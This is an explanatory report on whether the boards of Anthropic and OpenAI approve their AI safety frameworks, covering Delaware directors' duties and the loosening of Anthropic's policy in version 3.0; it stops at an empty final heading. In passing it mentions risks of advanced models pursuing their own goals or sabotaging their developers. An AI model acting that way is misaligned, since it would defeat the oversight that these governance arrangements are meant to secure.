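# Board adoption of AI safety frameworks and directors' oversight duties

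## What is a safety framework, and what does it mean for a board to adopt one?

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it will assess and limit the models' catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make biological weapons. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks began as voluntary promises that companies wrote themselves and can usually change, so it matters who inside a company has the power to change them.

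That power can lie with the executives who run the company day to day, or with the board of directors, the small group that governs the company and appoints its chief executive. Board adoption means that the board, or a committee to which it has delegated the power, approves the framework's text by formal vote, so changing the text requires another vote. Executives can adopt and change a management policy on their own authority, even if they tell the board about it or the board could overrule them. The two kinds of document can look identical to outsiders.

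### What a framework contains

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, is an example of a safety framework. It has the four elements that matter here: capability thresholds, safeguards, decision rules and an amendment clause.

A capability threshold describes an ability that would call for stronger protection if a model developed it. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them to catastrophic effect.

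Safeguards are the protections that go with a threshold. For this threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving what it calls ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (programs that screen a model's use for dangerous content), access controls, security controls, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the defenses.

Decision rules link risk assessments to the decision whether to go ahead. For example, Anthropic commits to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained if it has a model above a certain level of capability, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It also commits to delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Other rules determine who decides. At Anthropic, a staff member titled the Responsible Scaling Officer approves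 the relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model.

Under the amendment clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that can elect some of the board's members. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Every other commitment in the policy depends on this clause, because those who can amend the policy can also change its thresholds.

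### Who runs a Delaware company

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, like many large American businesses, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties wherever the companies have their offices. The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) explains a basic principle of that law: directors, not stockholders, manage the company, even though the stockholders' money is at risk.

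The principle rests on section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, under which the business and affairs of a corporation "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". The words "or under the direction of" matter because directors of a large company meet a few times a year and cannot run it themselves. They appoint officers, such as the chief executive, and leave most decisions to those officers and the employees below them. The bylaws or a board resolution set out the officers' duties.

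Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) that the law requires the board itself to authorize only the most significant corporate acts, such as mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. Allen did not list safety frameworks, but his list was open-ended, and one could argue that a promise to stop training models under certain conditions comes close to a fundamental change in an AI developer's business. Still, no general rule of Delaware corporate law singles out such a document for a board vote, so the company can choose whether to hold one unless another law applies.

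If the board chooses to vote, it has few formalities to meet. Under section 141(b) of the Delaware Code, a majority of the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, unless the company's charter or bylaws require more. On a board of nine, five directors can meet and three of them can approve the framework. The directors can also act without a meeting if all of them consent in writing or by email. The board can also delegate the decision to a committee, which may consist of a single director and may exercise nearly all of the board's powers. The main exceptions are changes to the bylaws and matters that the statute reserves for a stockholder vote, and a safety framework is neither. Board adoption alone is therefore weak evidence of how much thought the directors gave to the text.

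Directors will also depend heavily on what executives tell them, because few can judge for themselves whether a model is near a biological weapons threshold. Section 141(e) fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts the company selected with reasonable care.

### A ladder of board involvement

Several arrangements lie between a board that knows nothing of a change and one that must approve it. They can be ranked from least to most outside control over executives.

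1. Management decides alone: the chief executive signs a new version, and the directors learn of it when the public does.
2. The board is informed: executives adopt the new version and report it to the directors at their next meeting.
3. A committee reviews the change or may reverse it: a safety committee of directors reads the new version after executives have adopted it, and can order the old one back.
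4. The board must approve the text: executives can only propose a new version, as at Anthropic, and the old one stands until the directors vote.
5. An outside body must also consent: the directors vote for the new version, but it has no effect until a separate trust agrees.

The largest step is from the third rung to the fourth, because the effect of doing nothing changes there. A change that a committee may reverse stands unless the committee acts, while a change that needs the board's approval doesn't take effect until the board approves it. A framework under committee review is therefore still a management policy, however diligent the committee, whereas the board has adopted a framework that needs its approval to change.

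A company's board can be more involved in some decisions than in others. Anthropic sends changes in the text of its policy to the board, but only informs the board, in quarterly updates, of staff reports that the company may have breached the policy. Decisions about particular models go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Adopting a framework does not in itself mean that the board makes the decisions under it.

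Consultation and consent are also easy to confuse. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it changes the policy, but the Trust cannot block the change, so the amendment clause belongs on the fourth rung. The Trust must approve some narrower matters, such as the choice of outside experts who review the company's risk reports. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research organization GovAI, describes another case, in which both the board and the Trust must approve Anthropic's decision to go ahead if it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger that its model adds to what already exists.

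A company can give an outsider a veto over its board through its charter, because section 141(a) makes the board's authority subject to the charter. It can also use a contract, though the legal basis for doing so was uncertain until recently. In 2014, the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement that gave its founder and controlling stockholder the right to consent to many board decisions. A pension fund sued in 2023, and the Court of Chancery struck down parts of the agreement. Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* reports that the legislature then added section 122(18) to the corporation law in 2024, confirming that a board can grant stockholders contractual rights of this kind. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Chancery decision on January 20, 2026, because the challenge came too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware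 Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). Because the reversal rested on timing, the statute is the firmer support for giving a stockholder, such as a trust that holds shares, a binding say over a safety framework.

### What a board vote fixes

A board can normally reverse its own resolutions, so adopting a framework settles who must decide on changes but leaves the content as open to revision as before. Anthropic's policy had nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in less than five months of 2026. Some revisions were tiny. The May 2025 revision amended a footnote, according to Anthropic's page of past versions (Anthropic, 2026). Under an amendment clause like the current one, even a change to a footnote has to go to the board.

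The leading illustration of the rule, and of its one important exception, is a lawsuit that investors brought against the media company News Corporation. The company wanted its shareholders to approve moving its legal home from Australia to Delaware. The investors alleged that, to win those votes, it promised that any "poison pill" the board adopted would expire after a year unless shareholders ratified it. (A poison pill is a defense that makes a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive for the bidder.) The shareholders approved the move. Another company, Liberty Media, then raised its stake to just over 17% of the voting stock, and the board adopted a one-year pill, which it later extended for two more years without a shareholder vote.

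News Corporation responded to the lawsuit by arguing that it had only announced a board policy, which the board could revoke at any time. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's memorandum *Delaware Chancery Court Denies News Corp's Motion to Dismiss* (2005) reports that Chancellor William Chandler accepted the general rule that a board can revoke its policies at will, but held that the rule might not apply to a policy that formed part of a contract with shareholders. He let the case proceed, though he doubted that the investors could prove a contract. The company settled before they had to, by putting the pill to a shareholder vote. *Update on News Corp case*, by the law firm Cooley, reports that the company also guaranteed shareholders a vote on the matter for the next 20 years. Lieberman's *Justice Jackson in the Boardroom* concludes from the case that shareholders and directors may bargain with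 each other over who holds a given power.

A published safety framework looks much more like an ordinary policy than a contract with stockholders. The company addresses it to the public and does not negotiate it with stockholders in return for their votes, and the text provides for amendment. Cleary Gottlieb advised companies to include such a provision in their governance guidelines so that nobody could mistake the guidelines for a contract. The position might differ if an investor had bargained for a particular safeguard as a condition of buying shares.

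The same reasoning applies to the amendment clause. If only the framework requires a board vote to amend it, the board can vote to delete that requirement and hand the document over to management. A company could make the requirement harder to remove by writing it into its bylaws, although boards can often amend those too, or into its charter, which generally requires both board and stockholder approval to amend.

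### The duties behind the vote

Whoever approves a change does so under legal duties, and a handful of terms will recur.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. According to *The Delaware Way*, Delaware's guide to its corporate law, courts generally consider how much time the directors had, what they read and how critically, and whether they took expert advice. The standard is gross negligence, so a court steps in only if directors departed drastically from what a careful person in their position would have done.

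The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the benefit of the company and its stockholders rather than themselves. It also forbids them to break the law for profit. Courts now treat the duty of oversight as part of the duty of loyalty. According to a summary that lawyers published on Mondaq, the duty of oversight requires directors to set up a system for reporting serious risks, monitor it, and respond to the red flags it raises.

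The business judgment rule is a presumption in the directors' favor. If most of them have no conflict of interest and they decide with due care and in good faith, a court will not review the merits of the decision. Allen wrote in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* that even a decision a judge finds "stupid" or "egregious" does not make directors liable, so long as the process was rational or in good faith. The rule would ordinarily protect a board that loosened a safety threshold after proper deliberation.

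Exculpation removes most of the remaining liability for damages under the duty of care. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code permits a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of law. Since August 2022 the clause can also cover senior officers, though National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)* notes that it does not protect them against claims that stockholders bring on the company's behalf. An executive who carelessly rewrites a management policy is therefore more exposed to such claims than a director who carelessly votes for the same text.

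In a derivative suit, a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against directors or officers for harm they did to the company, and any damages go to the company. *Caremark* was a derivative suit, and its settlement brought the company a new compliance committee and other promises of closer supervision. Employees, users and members of the public who own no stock ordinarily cannot bring a derivative suit, even if a model has harmed them.

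A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs. PBC status widens what directors must consider when they vote on a safety framework, but does not by itself require a vote.

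The questions to answer about any AI developer, then, are who has to approve a change to its safety framework and who, if anyone, can hold the approvers to account.

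## Which AI developers' boards approve the framework and its changes?

Anthropic's board must vote on every change to its safety framework. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides on changes, and the board may reverse the decision.

OpenAI has two documents with separate rules. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. The company wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, so both documents are relevant here.

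The table lists approval of a framework's text separately from approval of a model's release. The rung numbers refer to the ladder in the previous section, which runs from management deciding alone (1) to an outside body holding a veto (5).

| Decision | Who proposes or advises | Who approves | What the board does | Rung | Where the rule stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: text of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approves | 4 | Version 3.4 (July 2026), section 4 |
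| Anthropic: ordinary Risk Report | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives the decision and the report | 2 | Version 3.4, section 3.4 |
| Anthropic: Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role | Internal experts | Board and Trust | Approves | 5 | Version 3.4, section 3.4 |
| OpenAI: text of the Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | May reverse | 3 | Version 2 (April 2025), Appendix B |
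| OpenAI: release of a model | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | May reverse | 3 | Version 2, Appendix B |
| OpenAI: text of the Frontier Governance Framework | Safety Advisory Group, certain officers or executive leadership | Not stated | Its safety committee sees material updates "for oversight" | 2 or 3 | May 2026, section 7.1 |

### Anthropic's board and the text of its policy

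The approval rule dates from the policy's first version. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit Trust*, a forum post that reproduces the company's 2023 announcement, records that the board had formally approved that version and would have to approve changes after consulting the Trust.

Anthropic's current amendment clause refers only to "the Board", which could delegate the vote to a committee. The obvious candidate is the board's safety and risk committee, which helps oversee the safety and security of the company's models, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. Sharma does not report that the committee can also approve the policy's text.

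The Long-Term Benefit Trust can advise on changes to the framework but cannot block them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees, under arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The consultation clause does not specify how early the board must consult the trustees or whether anyone must publish their objections.

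The Trust's influence over the text goes beyond consultation because it elects directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its initial public offering, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, puts that majority at four of the seven directors. The trustees could therefore remove a director who voted to loosen the policy against their advice, but only after the vote and only if they were willing to do so. Kevin Frazier, a law and AI specialist at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing the five trustees was a gamble of sorts on their character.

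The executives who propose changes also sit on the board. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. The amendment clause does not stop a chief executive from voting on a change he has proposed. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force shortly before the offering, one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant in early October 2026, which left six directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. The three directors whom the Trust had elected could therefore have all opposed a change and still lost.

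Anthropic's board approves the text of the policy, but much of the substance is in other documents. One of these, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic shares the Roadmap with the board and the Trust but does not require either to approve it, and it calls the goals public aims rather than hard commitments. In April 2026, Anthropic replaced the goal of launching a group of ambitious research projects with more detailed goals for the projects, because it had already launched them. That change was largely harmless, but Anthropic could also make a less welcome one without needing approval from the board or the Trust.

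Particular safeguards can also change without a board vote. Anthropic can change the specifics of its ASL-3 protections as long as they remain as robust, and it commits to publishing updates in its Risk Reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and decides how it applies. Only changes to the policy's text have to go to the directors, so an executive could relax a safeguard without their approval if the existing text already allowed it.

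Executives can be more cautious than the framework requires without a board vote. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its framework that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. A slow board can therefore delay a relaxation of the rules but not an emergency safeguard. This weakens the objection that board approval makes a framework too rigid for a fast-moving field.

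Outsiders can't easily see how the directors use their power. Anthropic publishes each version and lists the changes, but its page of past versions records no votes, dissents or advice from the Trust. About once a year, the company commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, which presumably include board approval. The policy does not commit the company to publishing the result.

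### OpenAI's executives and two frameworks

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders from different functions. It oversees the Preparedness Framework, assesses the risk that remains once a model's safeguards are in place, and makes recommendations to OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes final decisions for the group as needed. Leadership can also act without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The group can approve threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, but it only advises on most other matters.

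Changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follow the same route as other decisions. The group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership makes the final decision through the standard decision-making process. This implies, though OpenAI does not say so, that the chief executive can adopt a new version without a board vote, which makes the framework a management policy.

OpenAI's directors have an oversight role through their Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has visibility into the company's processes, can review decisions, and can require reports from leadership. Where necessary, the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. This power presumably covers changes to the framework, since leadership decides those too. However, the Preparedness Framework does not commit OpenAI to showing the committee a change before it takes effect, so directors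 might not know there is a change to reverse.

It has also become harder to tell which board holds the power. When OpenAI wrote the clause in April 2025, it could refer simply to "the OpenAI Board of Directors". Stokel-Walker recounts that in October 2025 the company converted its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The SSC now belongs to the Foundation's board and has separate powers over releases under an agreement with California's attorney general.

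How much the reversal clause adds depends on which board it refers to. If "the Board" means the operating company's directors, the clause mostly restates a power they already had, because a Delaware board can overrule its own officers whether or not a policy says so. If it means the Foundation's directors, the clause gives a say to a body outside the operating company, although many of the same people sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that this overlap makes it hard for those directors "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

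OpenAI called the framework a "living document" in the beta version of December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023) and again in version 2. It also undertakes to review the framework at least once a year. In the change log for version 2, the company describes its governance edits as clarifying the advisory group's role and lists no change to the board's. Version 2 was apparently still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied that version's definition of a Critical cybersecurity capability almost word for word.

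The Frontier Governance Framework has a more elaborate update procedure, but its outcome is less definite. Proposals can come from the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel or executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are needed. Material updates go "for oversight" to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. Other updates need not go to any director.

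In the section headed "Update and approval process", OpenAI does not identify who approves updates. "Oversight" could mean that directors read the new text and can send it back, or only that they receive it. OpenAI commits to publishing the changes and its reasons within 30 days of a material update, whereas Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. The public, and perhaps OpenAI's directors, could therefore learn of a change to OpenAI's framework only after it takes effect.

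OpenAI's two procedures also leave a gap. A material change to the Frontier Governance Framework must go to the SSC, but OpenAI makes no equivalent promise about the Preparedness Framework, which it regards as the foundation. The documents also differ somewhat in scope. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework extends to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If executives loosened a threshold only in the Preparedness Framework, the SSC might have to use its general right to ask for information to find out.

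### Who approves a release

At Anthropic, executives make nearly all decisions to release a model. Stokel-Walker found the company's prospectus unclear about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model, and Frazier had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board. The Responsible Scaling Policy is clearer, and mostly gives management the final say.

Its main instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers the dangers of the company's models, the protections in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Internal experts draft it, and the company gathers criticism from its staff. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans. After deciding, they send their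 decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust. Sharma described the same division of authority in late October 2026, more than three months after version 3.4 took effect.

The exception is when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. It makes sense to treat this case differently because a company can proceed by arguing that its own models add little danger, even while conceding that the overall danger is high. That argument also becomes easier to make as competitors become less careful.

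When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies even partly on marginal risk, its report must include a comparison with competitors' models and safeguards, an account of how that comparison affected its assessment, and the steps it took to alert the public and encourage regulation. It needs the two approvals only if the marginal-risk argument plays a major role.

Much then depends on who decides what counts as major. Anthropic assigns interpretation of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer and does not assign this judgment to the board. That officer and the chief executive would lose the final say if the exception applied, and they could avoid a vote by resting their case mainly on other grounds. The directors would receive the report and could object, but only after the officers had made their decision.

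Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed publicly, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. The approval rule refers to the Risk Report, so it is not obvious how the board and the Trust would veto a model released between reports.

The directors may also vote before they receive outside criticism. The policy requires external review when a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version omits important information. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each judge that the omissions are serious enough to require review. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will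 try to have the review finished before the directors vote.

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews a release, it can recommend deployment, request more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and recommend other conditions or stronger protections. Leadership then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. The Preparedness Framework does not require a board vote for any category of release.

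That holds even in the situation closest to Anthropic's exception, when another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself, but it must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions on the substance of the decision are more specific than Anthropic's, but the chief executive or a designee judges whether OpenAI has met them, while Anthropic would need the consent of its board and an outside trust.

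Outsiders cannot tell whether any director took part in OpenAI's response to possible Critical capabilities in its model Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in the model, which it had not yet released. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI introduced stricter controls, extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It did not mention the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the SSC in the announcement, and executives could have taken all these steps on their own authority.

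Sharma argues that companies should specify in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes, and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should have to record the reasons before the release. Sharma also asks how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement among its management, board and Trust. Under Anthropic's policy, the company needs approval from both the board and the Trust when marginal risk plays a major role, so a refusal by either should be enough to stop it from going ahead. The policy has no such rule for an ordinary Risk Report, and directors who disagreed with the chief executive would have to rely on their general authority over the company's officers.

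## Has board approval stopped frameworks from being weakened?

There is no known case of a board refusing to loosen a safety framework. Anthropic's directors had to approve version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and the company still gave up the policy's central promise. It is much harder to find out whether the need for a vote has ever prevented a worse change.

### What Anthropic gave up in version 3.0

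Anthropic acknowledged in the introduction to version 3.0 of its framework that earlier versions had committed it to reducing the absolute risk of its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Absolute risk is the whole danger a model poses, not just what it adds to the danger from rivals' models. The commitment implied that Anthropic would stop training or releasing models if its safeguards were not ready.

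Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The recommendations now include protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from state-backed thieves. GovAI points out that Anthropic also dropped a threshold for models able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model had crossed it, the company would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

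Anthropic removed the threshold at an awkward time. Two weeks earlier, on February 10, 2026, it had announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. However, Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable new models, and version 3.0 did not lower any protection then in place.

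In return, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties, chiefly the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap described earlier. The reports cover some models that only its own staff use, and in them the company must acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its marginal contribution is small. When the policy requires outside review, the reviewers see a nearly complete Risk Report and may publish their criticism, though Anthropic said in February that none of its models yet required such a review. The company also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

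### The reasons, and who accepted them

Anthropic's main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, it argues, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says three circumstances made the old promise harder to keep. First, tests of dangerous abilities gave ambiguous results. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. Second, government action on safety was slow. Third, the highest security standard might be impossible for one company to reach alone.

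Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a personal defense of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next major thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching protections ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something equivalent. He thought such a pause would be a mistake unless other developers did the same. He also argues that rigid commitments can tie a company to measures that turn out to be bad for safety, and can tempt staff to satisfy the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose.

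Critics replied that a promise dropped when it becomes hard to keep was never much of a promise. In the LessWrong debate over *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Another wrote that people had relied on it when making career decisions. Karnofsky answered that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what. In a comment in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

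The old promise did have an exception. According to GovAI, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI's reviewers disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favorably, because they thought an honest statement of limits was better than a commitment the company would not keep. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more, including board approval before it deployed models above a certain capability.

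### What the directors did

The public knows almost nothing about the board's part in this. Anthropic's announcement sets out the company's reasoning at length but does not mention the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and readers cannot tell from it how long the directors spent on the draft.

Several earlier revisions, adopted under the same approval rule, also loosened requirements. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, explaining in the change log that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. If the directors followed the rule, they voted to give up their own power to approve tests in advance. The same revision lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after Anthropic had overrun the shorter interval by three days. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, the company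 revised a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that theft by such insiders had little bearing on the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address.

These changes show that a framework can become less strict even when it requires board approval. Not all of them were bad, since a thorough test every six months may be worth more than a rushed one every three.

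### OpenAI's revision without a required vote

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 under a rule that left the decision to management. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now release "high" risk models once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. This slightly overstates the change, because the 2023 framework measured risk after safeguards, so a dangerous model with strong safeguards might have been eligible for release under either version.

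Other changes narrowed what the framework covers. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion, such as mass political manipulation, as a category to test before release, and moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list for further research. It also added the clause, described earlier, on rivals that release dangerous models without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argued that such a release would raise the danger everywhere and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. For the revision as a whole, OpenAI cited the need to plan safeguards for stronger models, faster releases that called for automated testing, and lessons from the past year.

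Reactions were divided, much as they later were over Anthropic. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The critic Gary Marcus read the clause about rivals as a sign that nothing the company said about safety was fixed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given further training), but was glad overall that it had updated the document. Other specialists praised the clearer risk categories. One safety researcher thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service, since it is hard to measure before release.

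### Why two cases cannot settle it

The histories of Anthropic and OpenAI give little support to the idea that requiring a board vote makes a framework harder to loosen. Anthropic needed a board vote to change its framework and OpenAI did not, yet Anthropic was six months ahead of OpenAI in having a broad exception for cases where rivals were careless. Anthropic then dropped its default promise, while OpenAI retained its own, subject to the exception.

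Version 3.0 shows that board approval does not always prevent a framework from being loosened, but approval may still sometimes prevent loosening or make it milder. Revisions that passed cannot rule this out. Testing it would require seeing the proposals that did not pass, which leave no public trace. An executive who expects directors to object may never send the draft, or may add something to win them over. The Risk Reports could have entered version 3.0 that way, or they could have been in it from the first draft. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year before it took effect, and some of that time may or may not have been spent persuading directors.

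The companies also differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of board approval. They revised their frameworks ten months apart, with different models, finances and pressures, and people disagree about whether the revisions made anyone less safe. If Karnofsky is right about the merits of version 3.0, a board that approved it did its job. Board minutes, successive drafts and the trustees' advice would be far better evidence than a third or fourth case of the same kind.

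### Enron's board and its code of conduct

Such a record exists for an older decision at the energy company Enron, because the company collapsed and investigators obtained its papers. In 1999 Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, proposed to run private partnerships that would do business with Enron, giving him an interest on both sides of each deal. Enron's code of conduct barred officers from profiting from a business that dealt with the company unless the chairman and chief executive found that the arrangement did not harm Enron's interests. Management made that finding and asked the board to ratify it.

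Enron's board agreed at a special meeting on June 28, 1999. The meeting lasted an hour and also covered a stock split and a new corporate jet, according to *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In October the directors approved a second, much larger partnership, on the condition that Enron's chief accounting officer and chief risk officer approve each deal and that board committees review the deals once a year.

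The conditions failed. A committee of Enron's board, led by William Powers, dean of the University of Texas law school, investigated the partnerships and published its findings, known as the Powers report, in February 2002. The committee counted more than 20 transactions between Enron and the partnerships in two years. It found the directors' annual reviews too brief and superficial to serve their purpose, but also found that management had withheld important information from them. The Senate subcommittee was harsher and concluded that the board had knowingly allowed the conflict. Directors did not learn until October 2001 that Fastow had made about $45 million from the partnerships. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

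Enron's directors voted to exempt Fastow on information from the people who wanted the exemption, and their vote made a bad arrangement look properly authorized. The comparison with safety frameworks holds in that respect, but it is limited because Fastow's exemption was a favor to one man with money at stake, whereas a revised framework is a public change of general policy.

### How the law responded

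Congress dealt with such exemptions in section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A public company must disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers and, if it has none, explain why. It must also promptly disclose changes to the code and waivers from it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) extended these requirements to the chief executive in its detailed rules. A company must now report a waiver within four business days, in a public filing or on its website, and give the date and the name of the person who received it.

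The SEC also requires companies to disclose implicit waivers. An implicit waiver occurs when a company takes no action within a reasonable time after an executive officer learns of a material departure from the code.

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both require listed companies to have a code of conduct. Only the board can waive the code for directors and executive officers, though the New York exchange also allows a board committee to do so. Nasdaq's rule applies to Anthropic, whose shares began trading there in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic described itself in its registration document as a "controlled company", a status that excuses a company from some of Nasdaq's governance rules but not from this one. The rule would cover the Responsible Scaling Policy only if Anthropic made compliance with the policy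 part of its code of conduct.

The evidence on whether the waiver rules work is thin and discouraging. In *Placebo Ethics* (2010), Usha Rodrigues and Mike Stegemoller compared the waivers that companies disclosed with the dealings with their own insiders that they reported in annual filings. Disclosed waivers were rare but the dealings were not, which makes it hard to argue that waivers were rare because the rule deterred misconduct. A likelier explanation is that codes are drafted to permit a conflict of interest once the right person has approved it, so an approved conflict complies with the code and there is no waiver to disclose. Enron could have made the same argument about Fastow, since its code allowed for approval.

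### What a comparable rule would require

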